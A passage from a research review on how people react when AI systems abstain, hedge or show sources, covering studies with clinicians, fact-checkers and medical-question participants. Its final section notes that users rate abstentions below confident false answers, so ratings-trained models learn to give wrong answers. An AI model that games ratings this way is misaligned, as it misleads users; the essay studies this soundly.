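They conclude that abstaining doesn't seem to harm a system's credibility, but with groups this small, the data can rule out only a fairly large penalty. Assuming equal group sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in competence between the abstaining software and the always-correct software runs from about −0.7 to +0.4 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of half a point. A difference between two groups would have had to be about two-thirds of a point for the experiment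 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A bigger problem is that software that mislabelled a third of the phrases got the same competence score as software that was always right. Each participant saw only one version and never learned the correct answers, so they had little basis for judging it. Equal ratings for the abstaining version may just mean that people couldn't tell how well any version was doing.

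The software also abstained only on phrases that people found hard, and participants knew in advance that it might abstain. They might be less forgiving if it abstained on an easy phrase. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest studying this in later work. Earlier studies reviewed by Wolczynski and colleagues found that users often dislike systems that decline for reasons of safety or policy.

### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

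A language model that looks things up can show what it found as well as its guess. When the bookkeeper's assistant abstains on the roof question, it could still show her the paragraph of tax guidance that distinguishes repairs from improvements. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*, on cases where a model was unsure.

The model, a version of Google's Gemini, checked whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority. Its confidence was 62% or less for 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The model was right on 60.5% of those 280, while people working alone were right on 67.3%. Other groups saw different parts of the model's work, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict or confidence.

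Showing the search results and quotations without the model's reasoning or verdict raised people's overall accuracy to 73.3%, the only significant overall improvement from any version. People improved from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the hidden verdict was right, and did no worse where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it where the verdict was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Telling people that the model had low confidence didn't prevent the drop.

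In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at checking facts, and the quotations no longer helped them. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were when working alone. A designer who tested the display only on beginners would miss this change.

### How far the pattern carries over

Both the wildlife and the text experiments offered two possible answers, so people without help could still guess at random. On an open question, a person may have no answer, and a model's uncertain guess could suggest something to check. The participants were mostly lay people in a single session. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey. Both did better when they knew the model had abstained, but the four messages affected them somewhat differently from the other participants.

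Bondi and colleagues warn that their specific results "are not likely to be robust across datasets", other uses of AI or levels of expertise. Later experiments support this warning. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes one by Hemmer and colleagues in which handing cases to people improved their performance, whether or not they knew about the handover. In the clinical experiment reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, announced abstentions led clinicians to miss more diagnoses than they did without AI.

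The mix of cases that a model hands over can also matter. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people sorted 150 galaxy pictures, all handed over by a classifier, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". They correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when the two types were equally common, but only 62% when nine in ten were smooth. They also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those were the majority. The most likely explanation is that people expect a mixture and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer, as students do in multiple-choice tests.

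Real systems can produce such runs, because classifiers tend to be least sure about types of cases that were rare in their training data. If the bookkeeper's assistant abstained mostly on repairs whose cost she should spread over several years, she might start to doubt that answer by the tenth repair. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that the cases they receive may be unbalanced, but they haven't tested whether the warning works.

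## Clinicians and withheld diagnoses

In the wildlife experiment, the classifier either answered or abstained on one question per picture, but many requests to an assistant have several parts. Suppose the builders patched the client's roof, replaced the gutters and added a skylight. The bookkeeper's assistant might be sure how to treat the first two costs and abstain on the third. The bookkeeper may then draw conclusions about the missing answer from the other two.

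Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of partial abstention on 259 clinicians in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, the clinical study contrasted above with the wildlife result. They used classifiers, rather than a language model, to estimate diagnoses from chest X-rays and patient records.

### Nine patients and three possible causes

Each clinician read nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient may have several of these or none. For each cause, the clinician rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be contributing, and a rating of 50 or more counted as a diagnosis. The clinician then chose whether to give diuretics, antibiotics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three causes. The researchers scored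 these decisions against the combined judgement of at least four physicians who had reviewed each patient's full record.

Clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the AI scored each cause. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores.

Before they could continue, clinicians in the second group had to correctly answer a question about what the message meant. The correct answer was that the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that the clinicians should judge for themselves. One wrong option was that the AI believed the condition was absent.

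### How the researchers chose what to withhold

The AI made 135 predictions, one for each cause in each of 45 patients, and 75% were right. The researchers, who knew the correct diagnoses, hand-picked 28 predictions to withhold instead of building a system to detect errors. They included three correct predictions (about 11% of the 28) to imitate an imperfect filter.

The filter also let nine or ten errors through, since the AI was right on 91% of the 107 predictions that everyone saw.

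Choosing abstentions by hand separates people's reaction to an abstention from the quality of the filter, but it also makes abstaining look better than it would in practice. The wildlife classifier would have been right on more than half of the pictures it handed over. A real system has to rely on its own confidence, which can be a very unreliable guide when it predicts several conditions at once. Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found that withholding uncertain predictions could substantially worsen performance on intensive-care data, because the models' calibration differed sharply between classes.

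### Fewer false alarms, more missed treatments

The main results cover the 28 predictions that the AI could withhold. The rates of missed diagnoses and treatments are calculated from judgements where the patient had the condition, and the rates of false diagnoses and unnecessary treatments from judgements where the patient didn't.

| Outcome | No AI | AI shows its prediction | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
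| Correct treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnosis | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnosis | 28% | 44% | 21% |

These figures come from the revised version of the paper, and the first version's differ by up to three points. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group with clinicians working alone. Seeing the mostly wrong predictions significantly lowered accuracy on both diagnosis and treatment, and significantly increased false diagnoses and unnecessary treatments. When the AI abstained, clinicians missed significantly more treatments. They also missed more diagnoses, but that increase was not significant. In the first version, treatment accuracy fell from 64% to 58% when the AI abstained, which was also not significant.

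The researchers did not test the two AI groups against each other. The claim that abstaining reduces the harm from wrong predictions rests on one group falling significantly below the baseline while the other did not, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. On these estimates, abstaining recovered nine of the ten points lost to wrong predictions in diagnosis, but only five of the twelve lost in treatment.

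Among 100 patients who need a treatment and 100 who don't, clinicians alone would make 71 errors, 31 of them missed treatments. If the AI showed its bad predictions, clinicians would make 96 errors, including 41 missed treatments. If it abstained, they would make 83, including 42 missed treatments. So abstaining is better than showing the prediction unless a missed treatment is more than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary one. That figure is fragile because it depends on a one-point difference between 41% and 42%. On these cases, clinicians would make fewer errors of both kinds with no AI than with one that abstains.

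The AI's other predictions made up for this. On the 107 predictions that the AI never withheld, treatment accuracy was 76% for clinicians alone, 81% in the group that saw every score and 83% in the group with abstentions. Across all 135, the averages were about 73%, 75% and 77%. Clinicians were most accurate overall with the AI that abstained, but the remaining harm was concentrated among patients whose condition it had left blank.

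The diagnosis figures suggest that clinicians were less willing to diagnose a condition when the AI abstained. They diagnosed it 7 percentage points less often both in patients who had it and in patients who didn't. About half of the withheld conditions were present, so the increase in missed diagnoses nearly offset the decrease in false ones, and accuracy hardly changed. The treatment figures fit this explanation less well, because clinicians gave fewer treatments to patients who needed them but no fewer to those who didn't.

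The comparison with clinicians alone is less secure because the unassisted cases always came first, so fatigue or practice could account for part of any difference. Missed treatments were almost equally common in the two AI groups, which would be expected if something they shared was partly responsible. A general reluctance to treat late in the survey does not fully explain the results, because missed treatments did not rise on the conditions where the AI's predictions were mostly right. A group that judged all nine patients without AI would settle how much of the difference came from case order.

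### Silence as a negative finding

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken an abstention to mean that the condition was absent. A clinician who sees a score of 90 for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia may reason that the AI would have flagged pneumonia if it had detected any. When the AI abstains completely, the clinician has no other output to compare the abstention with.

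Such reasoning is sound with some tools. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, so a mammogram without marks was a negative result. Twenty film readers used the software on 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and a different group of 19 judged the same cases without it. When the software had left a cancer unmarked, readers using it recalled the patient for further tests 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

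The readers who had the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, 81% compared with 90%. That difference wasn't significant, but the readers weren't randomly assigned to groups, so those with the software may have been less inclined to recall patients. The gap on unmarked cancers was much larger, and it remained after the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably impossible to see. Most unmarked mammograms in the sets these readers had seen before were normal, but a third of those in the new set were cancer cases, and nobody had warned the readers of the change.

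For the clinicians, an abstention was weak evidence that the patient had the condition. The condition was absent in 68% of all 135 judgements, but in at most 54% of those the AI withheld. Clinicians couldn't have known this, and they had been told during the check to read nothing into the abstention message. If they still took it as a negative finding, a correct definition at the start wasn't enough to stop them.

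### The pull of the diagnoses on display

The other explanation is that the diagnoses with a score came to mind more easily, so clinicians judged them more likely and neglected the rest. Psychologists call this availability bias.

The diagnoses named on a list can strongly affect the probabilities physicians assign. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses named, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered the same possibilities. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the shorter list and 16%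 with the longer one.

The effect extended to the tests people recommended. In another of their experiments, 148 medical students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and headache. When the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a CT scan. When it also named four more serious possibilities, 32% did.

This evidence doesn't transfer perfectly, because the clinicians with the abstaining AI lacked only a score and still had to rate all three causes by name. A closer parallel is a randomised trial, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, in which an AI gave physicians a list of possible diagnoses. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, physicians with the list made that diagnosis in 27 of 88 cases, compared with 34 of 88 for physicians without the list. The difference is in the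 expected direction but could easily be chance.

Clinicians also have a more defensible reason to neglect a diagnosis the AI has left blank. If the AI rates heart failure as very likely, that would explain the patient's breathlessness, so there is less reason to suspect a second cause. This is reasonable up to a point, but it fails for patients who have two conditions at once.

The two explanations predict different results for a patient whose three scores are all withheld. If clinicians treat a withheld score as a negative finding, they should still miss more diagnoses. If the displayed scores distract them, the extra misses should disappear when no scores are displayed. The existing data provide little evidence on this, since at least 18 of the 23 patients with a withheld prediction still had two scores on the screen.

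A new experiment could also withhold the pneumonia score and set the heart-failure score to either 10 or 90. The missing score would mean the same thing in both cases, so a larger drop in pneumonia diagnoses at 90 would suggest that the displayed diagnosis influences clinicians. The most direct test is to ask clinicians to guess the withheld score. If they interpret a missing score as a negative finding, most of their guesses should be below 50, and those who guess lowest should miss the most pneumonia cases.

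### Training, experience and difficulty

Jabbour and colleagues also split the results by training and by whether participants had used AI in clinical practice. Seventy participants were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, who train for less time than physicians.

| Group | Correct diagnosis: no AI / shown / abstains | Missed diagnosis: no AI / shown / abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 64% / 58% / 62% | 41% / 43% / 48% |
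| Assistants and nurse practitioners | 68% / 45% / 59% | 33% / 49% / 44% |
| Had used AI | 64% / 55% / 64% | 40% / 39% / 45% |
| Had not used AI | 65% / 55% / 62% | 39% / 46% / 47% |

Wrong predictions seem to have hurt the assistants and nurse practitioners far more than the physicians, so those two groups gained more when the AI withheld such predictions. All four groups missed more diagnoses when the AI abstained than when they worked alone. The groups were too small for the researchers to test any of this. The 45% in the second row, for example, has a confidence interval from 22% to 70%.

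The split by AI use has a further problem, because the two groups differed in other ways. Those who had used AI were older (median age 38 compared with 34), more often men (59% compared with 38%), and less often assistants or nurse practitioners (17% compared with 31%). Any of these differences could hide or imitate an effect of experience.

Clinicians also rated how difficult each patient was, from 1 to 4. The average was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 when the AI showed every score and 1.27 when it withheld some. The rise was small, but Jabbour and colleagues had expected an increase. They suggest that abstention may make clinicians think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors.

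Bondi and colleagues gave nearly the same explanation for why announcing an abstention improved accuracy. Extra effort can't explain both results unless another factor determines whether it helps. The clinicians also showed little sign of slowing down. The whole survey took a median of 20 minutes in the group with abstentions and 19 in the other.

### Gaps in a language model's answer

Getting a language model to abstain on part of a question is fairly easy when it works from supplied documents. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of three-part questions about matters such as visas and university admission. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When Mohammadi told them to answer only from the material and, where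 it had a gap, to "say so for that part", the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

The scoring in that experiment rates silence and "I don't know" as equally good, since neither contains an unsupported claim, but they may be quite different for a reader. Silent gaps are also common. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that when answers left out critical information after a user had asked for brevity, 78–96% of the omissions were not flagged.

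Neither of these works tested human readers, so how readers interpret such a gap can only be inferred from the clinical results. If people respond as the clinicians did, a partial answer will make them less likely to act on what it leaves out. The bookkeeper who reads that the patch and the gutters are deductible this year, and nothing about the skylight, may conclude that the skylight isn't. The effect could be stronger than in the hospital cases, where clinicians saw a message and had to rate the withheld condition anyway. It could be weaker because she asked about the skylight herself and may notice that the answer is missing, but that wouldn't help her if the assistant left out an issue she hadn't thought to raise.

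The answered parts can also suggest a false conclusion, and Mohammadi built this trap into the test questions. In one, the material includes the facts that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that family members get the same healthcare entitlement as the main applicant, but not what the surcharge buys. A model that stays within the material avoids claiming that healthcare is then free for the whole family, but a reader could still infer that from the answer.

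Designers could compare several ways of marking the gap:

- No mention of the skylight.
- "I haven't answered the part about the skylight."
- "I can't tell how to treat the skylight. That doesn't mean you can't deduct it."
- "The skylight is still open. You may be able to deduct it this year, or you may have to spread the cost. Check before you file."
- The same text as the last version, placed before the two answers.

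The third wording should help if people read an abstention as a negative finding. The fourth names both possibilities, as the longer lists did in the experiments by Redelmeier and colleagues, and should help more if the answered parts draw attention away from the rest. The fourth will probably work better, since the clinicians had already confirmed that an abstention expressed no opinion. Moving the text to the top tests whether readers stop looking once they have two usable answers.

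The test should include people who work without the assistant, and the right answer for the missing part should be yes for half of the questions and no for the rest. Researchers would need to count wrong deductions and missed deductions separately, because one can replace the other without changing overall accuracy. They should also record whether people looked the answer up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, they would need roughly 300 independent judgements per wording, and more if each person contributes several.

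## Answers that state a doubt

The bookkeeper's assistant could answer the skylight question with its best guess instead of leaving it open: "I'm not sure, but I think you can deduct it this year." This hedged answer gives her something to work with, and the stated doubt may prompt her to check it. But she may follow the guess anyway, as people often did when they saw uncertain guesses about wildlife photographs and shopping phrases.

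### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could use any source, including web searches. Most participants also saw an answer to each question from Microsoft's Copilot, which the researchers had collected in July 2023. Half of Copilot's answers were right.

One group saw AI responses that opened with a plain yes or no. For a second group, half of the responses opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

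| Measure | Plain answers | First-person hedges on half | Impersonal hedges on half | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct final answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by 9 points. They also made people less willing to use the system, but hardly changed how trustworthy people thought it was. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly.

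The evidence that assistants should hedge in the first person is weaker than it looks. When the researchers compared the two hedged groups directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on agreement, which was 84.7% for plain answers and 70.9% for hedged ones. With the first-person hedge, agreement was 79.5% for plain answers and 73.4% for hedged ones, and that difference wasn't significant.

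The gain in accuracy was about the same for plain answers as for hedged ones. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those with a plain one, both about ten points better than the group that saw only plain answers. Seeing the system express doubt about some questions may have made them more careful with all of its answers. That helped here because half of the answers were wrong. With a more accurate system, the same caution could lead people to reject good advice.

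The wording may also affect what people think causes the doubt. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed it to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper "It's unclear whether you can deduct the skylight", she may conclude that the tax rules are unclear and see little point in looking them up. A few participants thought the system hedged to avoid liability or because its makers didn't allow it to give medical advice. Someone who interprets a hedge that way has no particular reason to doubt the answer that follows.

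### How sure readers think the model is

A real assistant would try to hedge when it was unsure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how well readers can judge a model's reliability from its words. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

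The researchers could also see the model's internal confidence, which readers normally can't. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

The models' internal confidence and readers' estimates can be compared by how often each is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, compared with 59–60% for readers' estimates. The models' ordinary explanations left out most of the information in their internal confidence about which answers to doubt. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

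In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose at each step. Readers also trusted long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with only the opening phrase. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation after "I am not sure" can therefore cancel part of the hedge's effect.

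To simulate a model whose wording matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when "I am not sure" appeared with a low-confidence answer. In this subset, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The hedges helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but participants had no better answers to replace them with. Hedging did improve participants' accuracy in the medical experiment, perhaps because they could search the web.

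The researchers produced the hedges by instructing the model to mention that it was unsure, which sometimes changed its reasoning as well as its tone. In one question, two carts collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but the unsure version added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. Inserting a fixed phrase before an existing answer, as in the medical experiment, avoids this problem.

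### When the reader is already sure

The bookkeeper's response to a hedge also depends on her own confidence. In *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), 112 participants used eight facts about a person, such as occupation and education, to predict whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. Each participant answered, saw the prediction of a classifier (not a language model), and answered again. The classifier was right in 75% of cases, about as often as the participants were on their own.

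The cases were divided equally into four types, based on whether people tended to be sure or unsure and whether the classifier's confidence was above 80% or at most 65%. Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction. Others also saw its confidence, its past accuracy or an explanation.

The advice mostly helped when people were unsure and the classifier's confidence was high. Their accuracy on those cases rose significantly in three of the four groups. When people were sure and the classifier's confidence was low, their accuracy barely changed. When people were unsure and the classifier's confidence was also low, their accuracy rose significantly in only one group. People's ratings of how much they relied on the classifier varied about three times as much with their own confidence as with the classifier's.

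A model that hedges appropriately does so only when its confidence is low, so these results suggest that its hedged answers will seldom help much. The bookkeeper will probably ignore a hedged answer about the skylight if she is already sure, and if she isn't, the assistant's guess may be no better than hers.

The hedge might help her more if it included the assistant's record. One group in the salary experiment learned that the classifier was right 91% of the time when it predicted a lower salary, but only 59% of the time when it predicted a higher one. When these participants were unsure and the classifier's confidence was high, they switched to its answer in 89% of disagreements where it predicted a lower salary and 41% where it predicted a higher one. People who saw only the confidence score switched in 60% and 57%, respectively. There were too few disagreements for a reliable test, but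 the pattern is a reason to try a hedge like "I often get skylights wrong" instead of "I'm not sure".

### Learning what a confidence signal means

People also interpret a hedge in light of how the assistant usually talks, so "I'm pretty sure" sounds stronger from an assistant that usually hedges. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trivia game in which participants saw a question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", with the answer hidden. They could rely on the answer and win or lose points, or choose to look it up later for no points. They relied on moderately confident phrases about 5 percentage points more often when the AI otherwise sounded doubtful than when it otherwise sounded certain.

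With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for an overconfident or underconfident AI. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people play 50 rounds of a game with a simulated AI. In each round, they watched an animation of coloured dots for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common and its percentage confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's confidence. The AI was right half the time in every version of the game.

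| AI's stated confidence | People's accuracy, rounds 1–10 | People's accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

People adapted well as long as higher confidence still meant a better chance of being right. When the researchers reversed this relationship, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions.

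Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If the AI states confidence c, the person believes that it is right with probability v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. After each round, the person adjusts both in proportion to how far v was from the actual result. With the average values for people whose AI was overconfident, a person would initially take a stated 60% to mean about a 70% chance that the AI was right. After 50 rounds, they would take it to mean about 32%, which was still much too high because this AI was almost always wrong when it stated 60%.

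Practice seems to work better than information alone. When Zonca and colleagues gave participants accuracy and confidence figures, the participants still misjudged their advisers. But the bookkeeper won't get 50 quick results, and by the time she hears from the tax office, the developer may have replaced the model. She can also learn less from a verbal hedge than from a percentage, since "I'm not sure" could cover both an answer with a 30% chance of being right and one with a 65% chance.

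### What gets people to check

Hedges help most when people can check another source, so it matters whether they do. In the medical experiment, people in the first-person group reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of questions with a hedged answer and 23.0% of those with a plain one. The group without AI did so for 92.9%. A hedge led to some extra checking, but far less than having no AI answer. The group without AI also took less time per question, 1.6 minutes compared with 2.1 for the group that saw plain answers.

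Showing doubt in more detail doesn't necessarily make people check answers more. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people answers to medical questions from GPT-4o-mini. When the display shaded uncertain words in red, people agreed with the model more often than when it showed no uncertainty. When it gave a separate score for each step of the reasoning, they checked outside sources less. Neither display reliably improved accuracy. Readers may have assumed that anything not marked as doubtful was safe.

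Links to sources did better in an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose hard questions and varied whether the AI's response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Response | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
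| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, while sources helped them follow right answers and reject wrong ones. Given the size of these effects, adding an explanation to an answer that already has sources improves accuracy only if the answer is more than about 57% likely to be right. For a more doubtful answer, the assistant would do better to give only the sources. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that search results and quotations helped people most when the model's reasoning and verdict were hidden.

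Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link, though. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked a link and 24.2% of the time if sources were available but they didn't click. Part of that difference may arise because careful people probably check more and also make fewer mistakes.

Some of the AI's wrong answers came with self-contradictory explanations. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. When the AI's answer was wrong, people were right 30.3% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time if it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, which occurred in only three of the 12 wrong explanations, so those three questions may have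 differed from the rest in other ways.

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, combined hedges with sources. Its six participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. That effect is much bigger than the one in the medical experiment, but the study is too small to establish its size. Oddly, the published averages also imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one, although they had no obvious way to tell which was which.

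### Hedging or abstaining

No experiment from 2026 seems to give some people a hedged answer and others an abstention on the same questions. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, for example, everyone who had an AI saw an answer. The closest evidence is still the 2024 medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, because it included a group without AI. They did not test that group against the groups that saw hedged answers, but they reported accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and wrong.

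| What people saw | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer (first-person group) | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Compared with no AI, a hedged answer raised accuracy by 11.3 points when it was right and lowered it by 12.7 points when it was wrong. If p is the chance that the answer is right, hedging is better than showing nothing when

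p × 11.3 > (1 − p) × 12.7,

which means when p is above about 53%. The same calculation favours a plain answer over a hedged one when p is above about 74%. On these figures, the assistant should answer plainly above 74%, hedge between 53% and 74%, and abstain below that. The answer about the roof, with its 60% chance of being right, should come with a hedge.

These thresholds could easily be off by ten points or more, because they rest on eight questions and about 100 people per group. With the figures for the impersonal group, hedging is never the best choice. People in that group were right 83.1% of the time after a right hedged answer and 48.0% after a wrong one, compared with 94.8% and 32.8% for plain answers. Abstaining is better when the model's answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, and a plain answer is better above that.

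Both calculations also assume that abstention is neutral. The participants without AI nearly all searched for themselves, and people whose assistant abstains may not.

Suppose the bookkeeper is right 90% of the time if she looks up the tax guidance and 50% of the time if she guesses, and the assistant's answer is 60% likely to be right. If a hedged answer leads her to look it up one time in three and she otherwise follows it, she will be right 70% of the time. If the assistant abstains, she will also be right 70% of the time if she looks up the guidance half the time and guesses otherwise, and 86% of the time if she looks it up nine times in ten. The amount of extra checking an abstention prompts can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the withheld answer.

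On an open question, a hedged guess can help the reader find the right answer even if the guess is wrong, a benefit that these yes-or-no experiments can't show. Hedged guesses are most useful when they are easier to check than to come up with. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper "I'm not sure, but the skylight may count as an improvement", she can look up "improvement" in the guidance, and the passage she finds may settle the question either way.

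A hedged guess is most likely to mislead the bookkeeper when she can't check it or is too busy to. In the medical experiment, people who saw a wrong hedged answer did nearly 13 points worse than people who saw none, so the hedge only partly protected them. In the trivia game, where the answers stayed hidden, people relied on the AI's most doubtful replies less than 10% of the time. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but people may take a doubt more seriously before they have seen the answer. Designers could test this with an assistant that states its doubt first, links to the guidance, and shows its guess only if the bookkeeper asks.

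## How users rate a system that declines

An abstention can improve the bookkeeper's decision and still annoy her. Developers have to take her annoyance seriously because they lose dissatisfied users and train their models on users' ratings. If she gives "I'm unable to answer that question" one star out of five and a confident wrong answer three, a model trained on her ratings will learn to give the wrong answer.

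In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States rate correct answers, false answers and abstentions in a single session. They call the abstentions "refusals".

### How the researchers made the answers

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They included "What happens if you swallow gum?" and "Can lawyers lie on their client's behalf in the U.S?" GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the test's reference answers into replies of two short sentences. For each correct reply, the researchers then had a model write a believable false version that changed important information. In the false reply about lawyers, for example, they could exaggerate details if it helped the case.

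The researchers compared every false reply with the reference answer by hand. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, independently judged whether the false reply still implied the correct answer. A question stayed in the pool only if both models judged that it didn't, and the first 36 questions to pass became the final set.

Each participant saw 18 of these questions. One group got nine correct and nine false answers. The others got either two abstentions and eight answers of each kind, or four abstentions and seven of each kind. When the AI abstained, some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also saw a reason, either that the AI hadn't found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The researchers assigned these reasons, which weren't based on anything the models had encountered.

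After each response, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and estimated how confident the AI was. They also rated the accuracy of each answer, and at the end they rated the whole system on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness.

### Satisfaction and accuracy

The last column gives average satisfaction over all 18 responses. Nahar and colleagues published the first and third figures, and the other three are calculated from their averages.

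| Group | Accuracy: correct / false | Satisfaction: correct / false | Satisfaction: abstention | Satisfaction: all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.98 / 3.06 | 3.78 / 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two, no reason | 3.86 / 3.06 | 3.75 / 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two, with reason | 3.89 / 3.05 | 3.77 / 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four, no reason | 3.92 / 3.11 | 3.75 / 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four, with reason | 3.91 / 3.16 | 3.78 / 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

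In every group that saw abstentions, people were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with abstentions. They were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions, even though they rated the false answers 0.8 to 0.9 points less accurate than the correct ones.

But these averages don't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false. The false answers scored about 3.1 for accuracy, slightly above the middle of the scale, so many participants must have thought they were at least partly right. A person who thinks an answer is probably right has good reason to prefer it to no answer. If participants were more satisfied with false answers they had rated 1 for accuracy than with abstentions, they would be valuing answers they didn't believe. Anyone can check this, because Nahar and colleagues have published their data.

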